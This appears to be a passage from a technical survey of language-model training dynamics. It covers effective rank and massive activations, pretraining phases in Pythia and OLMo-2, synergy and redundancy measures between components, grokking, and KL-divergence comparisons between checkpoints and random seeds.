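A single vector with a very large norm can largely determine the entropy. Language models often produce massive activations, which *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), citing earlier work, describes as a few coordinates with extreme, nearly constant values, mostly on the first token of a text or on delimiters. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a first token with a much larger norm than the others produces a dominant singular value. In the six models it examines, the first token's norm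 increases by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers, and matrix-based entropy drops at the same point.

Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Without centring, the effective rank is 1,000. If the other 999 vectors stay the same but the first becomes 1,000 times longer, its eigenvalue grows by a factor of a million, its share of the total rises to 99.9%, and the effective rank falls to 1.01.

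In the Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the large norms and the drop in entropy appear together early in training and persist. An early fall in the entropy of whole passages may therefore be caused by the appearance of one large vector, not by a change in the representations of ordinary tokens. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* tracks the share of the largest eigenvalue alongside the effective rank, which helps reveal this problem. Song and colleagues remove the first 16 tokens and the last one, then any token whose norm exceeds eight times the median. Li and colleagues use only the last token of each passage, so their matrix excludes the first token's vector.

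The directions with the most variance may also matter little for the model's answers. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from the representations of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, its accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about what guessing among four answers would give. Keeping the top 50 gave 31.8%. They take these results as a reason to measure the full spectrum. But the results also count against the effective rank, because a change in the largest eigenvalues alters every eigenvalue's share of the total. The effective rank can therefore rise or fall because of directions that the model barely needs for the task.

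### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues measured the effective rank and the decay exponent in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, which were trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 web passages of up to 512 tokens and took the final-layer vector of each passage's last token. The model predicts the next token from this vector, which can contain information from the whole passage. By their estimate, the calculation needs about 10,000 passages, and the computation required grows with the square of the number of activations per vector.

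They describe three phases:

1. In the "warmup" phase, the effective rank collapses while the learning rate is still ramping up. At step 1,000, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 answered prompts with loops, in one case repeating the word "dark" until the output ended.
2. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the representations expand into more directions, and the effective rank grows two- to threefold.
3. In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrates along the leading directions again. The effective rank falls and the decay exponent rises.

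The pattern held across different numbers and lengths of passages, other collections of text, and intermediate layers. Each curve comes from a single training run, so these checks do not show how much the pattern depends on randomness in training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 also showed signs of another expansion and contraction late in training.

Some independent support comes from time-series data. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a preprint, reports that a randomly initialised model trained on such data also collapsed and then expanded, so the first two phases are not specific to text. A model that started from language-trained weights seemed to skip the collapse.

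The late contraction is also different from compression on the information plane. Li and colleagues report the contraction in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, but Conklin and colleagues found that the same model's representations were still expanding late in training.

### What the models learn in each phase

To connect the phases with behaviour, Li and colleagues compared five Pythia models with a counting model. The counting model finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts the next token from what followed it there. On questions from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, about 89% of these endings were at most five tokens long, so the counting model mostly uses short contexts. Li and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the probabilities that the Pythia models and the counting model gave to the answers. This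 correlation rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

Accuracy on SciQ improved in both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly around when the correlation levelled off, and most of its gain came during the contraction. Li and colleagues conclude that models memorise short sequences while their representations expand, and learn long-range dependencies while their representations contract.

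The evidence for short sequences is fairly direct, but the evidence for long-range dependencies is weaker because TriviaQA also tests factual knowledge. A model that has stored more facts would score higher without using context any better. A more direct test would measure how much the loss falls at each checkpoint when the model receives a longer passage.

Across checkpoints, accuracy on SciQ correlated negatively with the effective rank (−0.62 to −0.89). These correlations are hard to interpret because both quantities change with training time, and the p-values treat successive checkpoints as independent. Li and colleagues call their findings mainly correlational.

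Comparing separate training runs avoids part of this problem. The preprint *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compares 108 small models that differ in size, training data, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. It concludes that effective rank is "predictive but not deterministic" of performance. However, it measured the rank of the readout matrix, not of the representations.

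### A linear model of the phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a network simple enough to analyse. It turns each input into a vector of $d$ features with one matrix and into scores for the possible tokens with another, $W$. Let $F$ hold the features of all examples, and let $A$ hold the predicted probabilities minus the correct answers. Gradient descent then changes the two matrices at the rates

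$$\dot F = -\eta A W^{\top}, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^{\top} A$$

If $F^{\top}F = WW^{\top}$ at the start, the two sides remain equal, so the features and the readout share the same axes and singular values. Each singular value then changes at a rate proportional to its own size:

$$|\dot\sigma_i| = \eta\,|g_i|\,\sigma_i$$

where $g_i$ measures how much of the remaining error lies along axis $i$. Frequent tokens contribute most of the error early on, so the network separates them first, and the axes of the features and the readout align. The representations then expand as predictions for the frequent tokens become more confident. Rare tokens separate last. By then the network has no unused directions for them, so it reuses existing ones, and the strongest direction grows fastest.

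If every singular value grew by 10%, the shares and the effective rank would stay the same, so proportional growth alone would not explain the final contraction. The dominant axis must also have a larger $g_i$ for its share to grow.

The contraction appeared only when tokens differed in frequency and the features had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. When either condition was missing, the representations expanded and then levelled off. Real models meet both conditions. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia has 2,048 activations per vector and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. But the toy network has no attention, and its inputs are perpendicular, which prevents learning on one example from directly changing the features of another. The toy network shows that the training objective can produce the three phases, but not why they should coincide with learning short and long contexts.

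### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The same team tracked the effective rank of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1 model through three kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, steadily raised the rank. So did direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes answers that pass an automatic check more probable, steadily lowered it.

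To study how supervised fine-tuning affects behaviour, the team fine-tuned checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on one set of conversations. Starting from later checkpoints lowered the loss on new conversations from the same set but raised it on another set. A language model then compared these models' answers with those of copies fine-tuned on the other set. It preferred the answers from the models fine-tuned on the first set 14% of the time for early checkpoints and 9% for later ones. The effective rank before fine-tuning also rose with longer pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rank from other effects of the extra training.

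Li and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the effect of preference optimisation. The preference optimisation loss has the same form as a contrastive loss, which separates a positive example from a negative one. Earlier work on images found that contrastive losses expand representations.

After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model was more likely than before to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in 256. This is consistent with the model producing a narrower range of solutions. It is unknown whether the smaller effective rank causes the narrowing.

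### Two preprints on Pythia

Song and colleagues use a different count of directions, the participation ratio:

$$d_C = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It is 4 for four equal eigenvalues, but for eigenvalues of 7, 1, 1 and 1 it is 1.92, lower than the effective rank of 2.56. Song and colleagues calculate it separately for each of 96 long documents, from the variation among that document's tokens. In the deeper half of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, it drops sharply at first, recovers, and falls again late in training. Its median over the checkpoints from step 6,000 onwards is 79, but at the final checkpoint it is 27. Song and colleagues note that this pattern resembles the earlier results on effective rank.

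Most deep-layer states enter the region typical of finished models between steps 256 and 512. This boundary cannot be located more precisely because Pythia has no public checkpoints between those steps. However, 89% of the untrained network's deep-layer states also lie in that region. They do not stay there, because each layer keeps moving them in nearly the same direction. The position of the states alone therefore does not identify the phase.

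Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, starts from a pattern in image classifiers. Late in training, the representations of all images in a class converge on a single point, which researchers call neural collapse. To look for a counterpart in language models, Abrahao grouped vectors from the next-to-last layer by the token that came next, then sorted the tokens into ten categories with similar average vectors. The total variance splits exactly into three parts:

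$$\underbrace{\sum_c n_c s_c^2}_{\text{within tokens}} + \underbrace{\sum_c n_c \|\mu_c - m_{k(c)}\|^2}_{\text{between tokens in a category}} + \underbrace{\sum_k N_k\|m_k-\mu\|^2}_{\text{between categories}}$$

Here $n_c$ and $N_k$ count the vectors for token $c$ and category $k$, $s_c^2$ is the variance of a token's vectors, and $\mu_c$, $m_k$ and $\mu$ are the average vectors for the token, its category and the whole sample. For example, one token's vectors might lie at 1 and 3 on a line, and those of another token in the same category at 5 and 7, while a second category has the same values with negative signs. The total variance is then 21, made up of 1 within tokens, 4 between tokens in a category and 16 between categories.

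Real models look very different from this example. In 13 of 14 finished models, 79–91% of the variance lay within tokens and only 4–12% between categories. In Pythia, the share between categories went through five phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Share of variance between categories |
|---|---|---|
| Dormancy | up to 16 | about 3% |
| Onset | 32 to 64 | rises severalfold |
| Overshoot | peak between 64 and 512 | 15–21% |
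| Reallocation | minimum between 4,000 and 32,000 | 5.7–6.5% |
| Partial recovery | after the minimum | rises by a factor of 1.5–1.8 in four of six sizes |

The share recovered slightly in the 6.9-billion-parameter model but kept declining overall in the 1-billion-parameter model. Abrahao left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because of faulty checkpoint files.

Before repeating the analysis on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, Abrahao set four criteria for success, and the results met three. The share between categories rose from 0.2% to 20.1% by about 1 billion tokens, fell to 8.3% at 21 billion, and rose again to 12.4% by 1.3 trillion. Abrahao notes that the timing of the minimum matches Pythia's, which falls between 8 and 67 billion tokens. However, the OLMo-2 series has no checkpoint between 1 and 21 billion tokens, so its true minimum could be considerably earlier.

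Abrahao also explains why the variation within categories does not disappear. If the choice between two tokens in a category depends on context, the representations must vary enough to change the model's preference. For two tokens, the variance $D$ within the category satisfies

$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\, I$$

where $\bar q$ is the average probability of the first token, $I$ is the information in nats that the context gives about the choice, and $R$ is an upper limit on the distance between the tokens' rows in the readout. The bound links variance to mutual information, but only in one direction. In all 286 pairs of tokens that Abrahao tested, the variance along the relevant direction exceeded its minimum, and the median was 21 times as high. The bound therefore doesn't determine how large the variance is. Even so, pairs for which the context gave more information also tended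 to have more variance in this direction, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

### Where the phases agree

The dates agree only in part:

| Measured quantity | Early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank across passages | falls during the learning-rate ramp-up | rises | falls |
| Participation ratio within documents | falls | rises | falls |
| Share of variance between categories | rises from steps 32–64, peaks by 512 | falls | partly recovers in most sizes |

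The boundary that Song and colleagues found, between steps 256 and 512, lies within the range in which the category share peaks, but category structure clearly begins to form earlier. In the middle and late parts of training, the category share rises as the two counts of directions fall, and vice versa. This makes some sense, because the averages of ten categories span at most nine directions, so moving variance into those directions tends to concentrate the spectrum. But the category share never exceeds 21% in Pythia, which is too little to explain the early collapse by itself.

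The measures also describe different things. Exchanging vectors between tokens would change Abrahao's shares but not the effective rank, which does not depend on which token each vector belongs to. A model could also spread different documents over more directions without changing the variation within each document. One late phase can occur without the other. Li and colleagues report a late contraction in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, as in the other models, but its category share does not recover.

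## Synergy and redundancy between components

Effective rank describes a layer's activations as a whole, not how individual components contribute. Two attention heads might carry the same fact, or each might be useless until a later layer combines them. Redundancy is information about a target that several components each carry, while synergy is information available only from the components together. Some researchers have tracked both quantities during training and argue that networks gain new abilities when synergy rises.

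### Two sources and a target

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ into four parts: redundancy $R$, information unique to each source ($U_1$ and $U_2$), and synergy $S$. Researchers call the method partial information decomposition. Mutual information provides three equations:

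$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

In the earlier example of two independent binary activations, the target is their exclusive-or, meaning whether they differ. Each source alone carries 0 bits about the target, but the pair carries 1 bit. If no part can be negative, $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ must all be 0, so the whole bit is synergy. If both sources are instead copies of the target, each carries 1 bit about it, and so does the pair. Subtracting each of the first two equations from the third then shows that the unique information and synergy are 0, so the whole bit is redundant.

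Most cases are less clear-cut, because three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

$$R - S = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

so the mutual information fixes the difference between redundancy and synergy, but not the size of either:

| Target | Each source alone | Both sources | Redundancy minus synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two independent bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | −1 |
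| A bit that both sources copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | +1 |
| Both of two independent bits, side by side | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 |
| One of three values; one source shows whether it is the third, the other whether it is the second | 0.92 bits | 1.58 bits | +0.25 |

To finish the calculation, researchers have to define one of the four parts, usually redundancy. One common definition is the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$, which gives 0.92 bits of redundancy and 0.67 bits of synergy in the last row. Williams and Beer instead take the smaller amount of information separately for each value of the target, then average. For every value, the less informative source rules out only one of the three possibilities, which provides 0.58 bits. This gives 0.58 bits of redundancy and 0.33 bits of synergy.

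The third row caused more controversy. Both definitions give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although the sources are independent and each supplies its own half of the target. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture redundancy. A later definition by Bertschinger and colleagues gives 1 bit of unique information to each source and no redundancy or synergy. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use that definition to detect repetitive steps in a model's written reasoning, though not to compare checkpoints.

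No definition is generally accepted. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable. The identity axiom says that when the target is the pair of sources, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between the two sources. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, with three sources, no definition can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every part non-negative.

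The number of parts also grows rapidly with the number of sources, because information can be redundant between, for example, one source and a synergistic pair. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18 and six give 7,828,352.

### O-information

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, avoid the choice of definition by measuring only the balance between redundancy and synergy. Their O-information treats all $n$ variables alike and needs no target:

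$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(X_j) - H(X_{-j})\big]$$

Here $X_{-j}$ means all the variables except $X_j$. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does.

Take the two source bits and their exclusive-or as three variables. Any two determine the third, so the joint entropy is 2 bits, as is the entropy of each pair. Each variable alone has 1 bit, which gives

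$$\Omega = 2 + 3\,(1 - 2) = -1 \text{ bit}$$

For three copies of one fair bit, every one of these entropies is 1 bit:

$$\Omega = 1 + 3\,(1 - 1) = +1 \text{ bit}$$

With three variables, the O-information equals redundancy minus synergy, whichever variable is the target. For $n$ variables, computing it requires only $2n+1$ entropies. However, redundancy and synergy can cancel. If a network contains the exclusive-or triplet and, independently of it, the three copies, the O-information of all six variables is 0. Three unrelated pairs of variables also give 0, although they contain no interaction among three or more variables.

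### Testing components together

Exclusive-or shows why scoring components one at a time can be misleading. A probe that receives only one of the two inputs extracts no information about the target, so a researcher who probed every component separately would conclude that none of them had any.

Activation patching does better because flipping either input of an exclusive-or flips the output, so both inputs register as important. But the signed effects can cancel when averaged over many examples, because raising the first input from 0 to 1 raises the output when the second is 0 and lowers it when the second is 1. The two separate scores also can't predict that flipping both inputs restores the original output. With redundant components, patching one copy may have no effect if later layers can use the other, even when patching both would change the output.

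Some attribution methods do test combinations. For example, the circuit search of Tigges and colleagues patches everything outside a candidate circuit at once. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the least important heads from a translation model and rescored the remaining heads after each removal, in case some compensated. The final model kept 21% of the attention parameters, and its translation quality stayed within 0.15 BLEU points of the original.

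The most direct test compares the effect of removing two groups together with the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta_{\text{excess}} = \Delta_{12} - (\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)$$

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) applies this comparison to attention heads and feed-forward components in medical language models. It interprets a positive excess as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, but the textbook examples give the opposite signs. In an exclusive-or, the example of synergy, removing either input loses the whole bit and removing both loses no more, so the excess is 1 − 2 = −1. With two copies of the same bit, the example of redundancy, removing one loses nothing but removing both loses 1 bit, so the excess is 1 − 0 = +1.

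The clearest result in that paper is an excess of −1.8 for the model AlphaMed-8B, about 24% of the expected total. The paper suggests that the heads and feed-forward components overlap, but they could equally be consecutive steps of one computation that fails when either step is missing. The paper stresses that the result is a single, unreplicated measurement.

### Synergy before grokking

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy that occurs long after a network has fitted its training data. The jump is hard to predict from the training loss, so researchers look for a progress measure, a quantity that changes steadily before the jump. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) proposed synergy and redundancy between neurons as progress measures.

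They studied a network with two fully connected layers, 250 hidden neurons, and no attention, rather than a language model. It learns addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap around to 0 after 96. They trained it on 40% of the 9,409 possible input pairs, with five random seeds for each setting.

At each point in training, they grouped the 250 neurons into 10 clusters with similar activations and computed the O-information of all 1,013 combinations of two or more clusters. They used the lowest value to measure synergy and the highest to measure redundancy.

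The phases depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With a low setting of 0.1, there were five:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Performance on test sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | low | high | no generalisation yet |
| Emergence | rises | falls | loss peaks |
| Divergence | falls | falls | another small peak in loss |
| Delayed emergence | rises rapidly | rises rapidly | jump still to come |
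| Decoupling | falls | rises | accuracy rises |

With a weight decay of 2.0, synergy peaked higher during emergence and decoupling followed directly, so only three of these phases remained. The delay before the jump was also shorter. Clauw and colleagues suggest that the network first learns separate features, then combines them into a group of neurons that can generalise, and finally removes unnecessary connections.

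Synergy peaked early in the settings that led to grokking. At weight decays of 10 and 50, synergy stayed lower and the network never grokked. The team also tried three initial weight scales without weight decay. Synergy peaked at the middle scale but dropped rapidly at the other two and never recovered. These seven settings are too few to establish that an early peak reliably predicts grokking, and the team calls for more models and statistical tests.

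To check whether the synergistic neurons cause generalisation, the team trained them alone, with all other neurons set to zero. With weight decay of 2.0, this smaller network grokked in fewer epochs than the full one. But it did not differ much from a network made of the other neurons, which the team attributes partly to imprecise clusters.

The estimation method is another reason for caution. Clauw and colleagues estimated entropies with a Gaussian copula, which assumes that the variables follow a joint normal distribution once each has been rescaled. In such a distribution, pairwise correlations describe all the dependence between variables. The three variables in the exclusive-or example, the standard example of synergy, have no pairwise correlations, so this method would give them an O-information of 0 instead of −1. It can still detect synergy when one variable is roughly the sum of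 two others. The O-information here also doesn't include a target variable, so a peak shows that the clusters depend on each other, but not that they jointly carry information about the correct sum.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that such measures detect grokking without explaining it. They studied a one-layer transformer on similar arithmetic. In their account, weight decay spaces the embeddings of the numbers evenly, and the choice of training examples limits how high test accuracy can go. Their own progress measure is the average distance between the embeddings $\phi$ of consecutive numbers, where $p$ is the modulus:

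$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\|\phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\|$$

The measure reportedly follows the test loss closely. It is far easier to compute than the O-information of a thousand combinations, but it requires inputs with a natural order, which words do not have. The two accounts could both be right, since evenly spaced embeddings might change how neurons interact. Testing this would require computing both measures on the same training runs.

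### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied a related decomposition to attention heads in a preprint. Their method is as follows:

1. Give the model prompts from six categories, ranging from grammar correction to writing an empathetic dialogue, and let it generate 100 tokens for each.
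2. At every generated token, record the length of each head's output vector.
3. For each pair of heads, decompose the information that their two lengths at one token carry about their two lengths at the next.
4. Average the results over all pairs that include a given head. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

The decomposition in step 3 has two sources and two targets, which gives 16 parts. The analysis uses two of them: synergy that remains synergy at the next token, and redundancy that remains redundancy.

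In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, attention heads in the middle layers ranked as more synergistic, while heads in the early and late layers ranked as more redundant. The team found the same pattern among the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, which are feed-forward modules, only some of which process each token. The team calls the middle layers a synergistic core, after a similar pattern in studies of the human brain.

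Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also followed the 1-billion-parameter Pythia through intermediate checkpoints. At the earliest steps, the ranks showed no regular pattern across layers. The peak in the middle layers then formed gradually and stabilised, so it is a product of training rather than the architecture. They do not identify a step at which the pattern changed, and the result comes from one model. Because ranks show only which heads are relatively synergistic, the curve would stay the same if synergy doubled in every head while redundancy did not change.

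Two other papers report that redundancy grows during pretraining, though each defines it differently. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a linear function of some heads predicts another. In OLMo-2, this predictability was negligible at the start, and the heads in each layer became more aligned between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) trains a linear probe to predict a layer's attention output from the layer's input. In GPT-2, its redundancy score rose from 0.52 at step 10,000 to 0.72 at step 300,000. Neither score measures information about a target, so synergy could have increased at the same time. But the results make it harder to describe training as a simple shift from redundancy to synergy.

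Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether the synergistic core affects the model's behaviour. They removed heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the KL divergence from the original model's next-token predictions to the altered model's. Both models received the same preceding text, so early differences could not accumulate. The divergence grew faster than when they removed heads in random order. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, also fell more when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads than when they added it to random or redundant heads.

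These results show that the most synergistic heads are important, but not that synergy is the reason. Those heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random sets came from the whole model. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

In the fine-tuning experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by updating only the more synergistic half of its heads, only the more redundant half, or a random half. After reinforcement learning, the models with updated synergistic heads scored highest on MATH, on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the random condition and about 5 above the redundant one. Each condition had five runs, and the team reported the best late checkpoint from each. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions produced no significant difference between the conditions. The team suggests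 that reinforcement learning encourages generalisation and supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, but the experiments also used different training data, which could have contributed.

The team acknowledges that the length of an output vector is a crude summary of what a head does. If a head outputs one vector for "singular" and its exact opposite for "plural", both vectors have the same length, so the measurement misses the entire bit of information. The study also leaves out the feed-forward layers in the models where it measured attention heads.

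### Defining emergence

Researchers often call an ability emergent when they cannot trace it to any single component. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that such claims are too vague to compare or refute. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. Unlike a jump in a benchmark score, this criterion does not depend on the scoring rule.

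One of their tests asks whether a summary $V$ of the whole system predicts its own future better than the separate parts $X_k$ do:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+\ell}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+\ell})$$

where $\ell$ is the number of time steps ahead. Suppose $V$ is a bit that stays the same over time. If it is the exclusive-or of two random bits, neither part predicts it, so $\Psi = 1$. If three parts each hold a copy of it, $\Psi = 1 - 3 = -2$. The sum counts redundant information once for every part that carries it, so a negative result does not rule out synergy elsewhere in the system.

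Riedl and Rosas accept mutual information and O-information as practical tools, but argue that they are not enough on their own because researchers need the distinction between redundancy and synergy to interpret them. This is persuasive as a point about vocabulary, but less so as a way to settle disputes, because the answer still depends on the choice of parts, target, time scale and definition of redundancy, as they acknowledge.

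Accounts differ on which definition of redundancy the study of the synergistic core used. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues write that they use Williams and Beer's definition, but Riedl and Rosas describe the same study as using the smaller of the two mutual informations. In the three-value example, the synergy under one definition is double that under the other. The ranking of heads might be the same under both, but that needs checking.

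Measuring only pairs can also miss synergy among larger groups. If a target bit depends on whether an odd number of three independent inputs equal 1, any two inputs carry no information about it, so a study of pairs would find no synergy, even though all three together determine the target.

Estimation errors tend to inflate synergy. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that estimating these quantities from data requires the full probability distribution or an assumption about its shape, typically that it is Gaussian. Suppose a researcher sorts 10,000 samples of two sources and a target into 10 bins per variable. Even if all three variables are independent, the expected estimate is about 0.006 bits for each source and 0.064 bits for the pair, because the pair has 100 possible values. The difference appears as almost 0.06 bits of spurious synergy. Riedl and Rosas therefore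 recommend correcting for bias and comparing the result with shuffled data.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports that almost every pair of heads in BERT's first layer has the same mutual information, 6.215, and concludes that the heads are uniformly redundant. However, this number may reflect the sample size, since it equals the natural logarithm of 500 to three decimals. Counting 500 samples that all differ would give this estimate in nats even for unrelated heads.

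Riedl and Rosas predict that the O-information of a network's hidden representation will switch from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy in grokking. If it instead drifts smoothly along with training accuracy, their account is wrong. They cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support, but in that study synergy peaked before the jump, then fell while redundancy and test accuracy rose. This timing is evidence against the prediction, though not decisive, because Clauw and colleagues tracked the most extreme combinations of clusters instead of the O-information of the whole layer.

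## Divergence between output distributions

Researchers can compute the KL divergence between two language models' next-token predictions exactly, because the models give explicit probabilities and the divergence is a finite sum over them. Estimates of mutual information and synergy, by contrast, depend on how researchers model the distribution of a network's activations. Computing the divergence requires one pass of each model over the text and no labels. Researchers still have to choose the text and what to compare each checkpoint with.

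### Comparison with n-gram models

An n-gram model predicts the next token from the $n-1$ tokens before it, using counts from a body of text. A unigram model uses no context and predicts each token in proportion to its overall frequency, while a bigram model uses only the previous token. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) compares such models with checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

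They counted n-grams in Pythia's own training text, generated sequences of 2,049 tokens from the counts, and measured each checkpoint's loss on them. The generated text comes from a known distribution $q_n$, so its entropy is also known. Subtracting the entropy from the loss gives the divergence from the n-gram model to the checkpoint $p_\theta$:

$$D(q_n\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_n}\left[-\log_2 p_\theta(x)\right] - H(q_n)$$

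The unigram text has an entropy of 2.89 bits per byte and the bigram text 2.04. A checkpoint with a loss of 3.10 on the unigram text would therefore have a divergence of 0.21 bits per byte from the unigram model.

The loss on unigram and bigram text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first for unigrams and then for bigrams. It then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again. The loss on three- and four-token statistics did not rise this way, though the three-token curve levelled off at around the same time. Different random seeds barely affected the curves. Belrose and colleagues also trained two small models with a much longer warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate increases, but this did not consistently change the overall shape of the curves.

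The second fall may have occurred because a model that uses a long context can adapt to the unusual statistics of generated text. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the loss on bigram text became lower at later positions in a sequence than at earlier ones only after step 8,000, which fits this explanation. The fall does not mean that the models went back to predicting ordinary text from word frequencies. On natural sentences, Michaelov and colleagues found that the correlation with short n-grams declined after its peak, and declined more in larger models.

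Like language models, image classifiers learn simple statistics before complex ones. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that these classifiers first rely on means and covariances and only later on higher-order statistics. However, *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, points out that networks may instead learn the most frequent patterns first. If frequent patterns also tend to be simple, both explanations predict the same curves.

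### Comparison between random seeds

Two runs that differ only in their random seeds can show whether training leads to the same predictions each time. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, averaged the divergence at each step $t$ over contexts $c$ and pairs of runs $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

$$\bar D_t = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[D\big(p_{\theta,t}(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\theta',t}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\right]$$

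They used five runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and contexts for 4,662 tokens of the Pile's validation text. They found four phases:

| Phase | Steps | Divergence between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | up to about 16 | almost constant | nearly equal for all tokens |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | falls | approach overall token frequencies |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | rises | begin to depend on context |
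| Slow reconvergence | from 2,000 | falls slowly in larger models | make more use of distant context |

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase every model improved while the models grew less alike. This can happen if, for example, the next token is A or B with equal probability, and two models start by giving 25% to each of A, B, C and D. Each model has a loss of 2 bits, and the divergence between them is 0. Later, one gives 60% to A and 30% to B, the other gives 30% to A and 60% to B, and both give 5% each to C and D. Both losses have fallen to 1.24 bits, but the divergence has risen to 0.30 bits.

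The early dates match those from the n-gram comparison, but this is not independent confirmation, because runs that all approach the same token frequencies must also approach each other. The comparison between seeds is more informative after step 256, when the runs could have learned to use context in the same way but did not.

The runs' output distributions converged for frequent tokens and function words such as "the", but for rare tokens they were further apart at the end of training than at the start. For the smallest models, the average divergence between runs was about the same at the end of training as at initialisation.

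Fehlauer and colleagues chose KL divergence over correlation because two models can be highly correlated and still give different probabilities. For example, two unigram models that differ only in how sharply they favour frequent tokens have a correlation near 1.

The learning rate is still increasing during the early phases, which may affect when they occur. The three smallest models share a learning rate but differ in how well their runs agree, so the learning rate can't explain that difference. One of the five runs at 410 million parameters is also questionable, because another team excluded that seed after finding spikes in its training loss. This run may have inflated the late divergence at that size.

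### Comparison with earlier checkpoints

That other team was Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They ran each model on the same 10,000 passages from the Pile and stored only the log-probability of each whole passage. For two similar models, the divergence is approximately half the variance of the difference between their log-probabilities:

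$$D(p_i\,\|\,p_j) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_x\left[\ln p_i(x) - \ln p_j(x)\right]$$

This method needs far less storage than keeping every next-token distribution, and it works for models with different tokenizers. But the variance is unaffected by any change that is the same for all passages. If a later checkpoint encoded every passage in exactly 10 fewer bits, the estimate would be 0.

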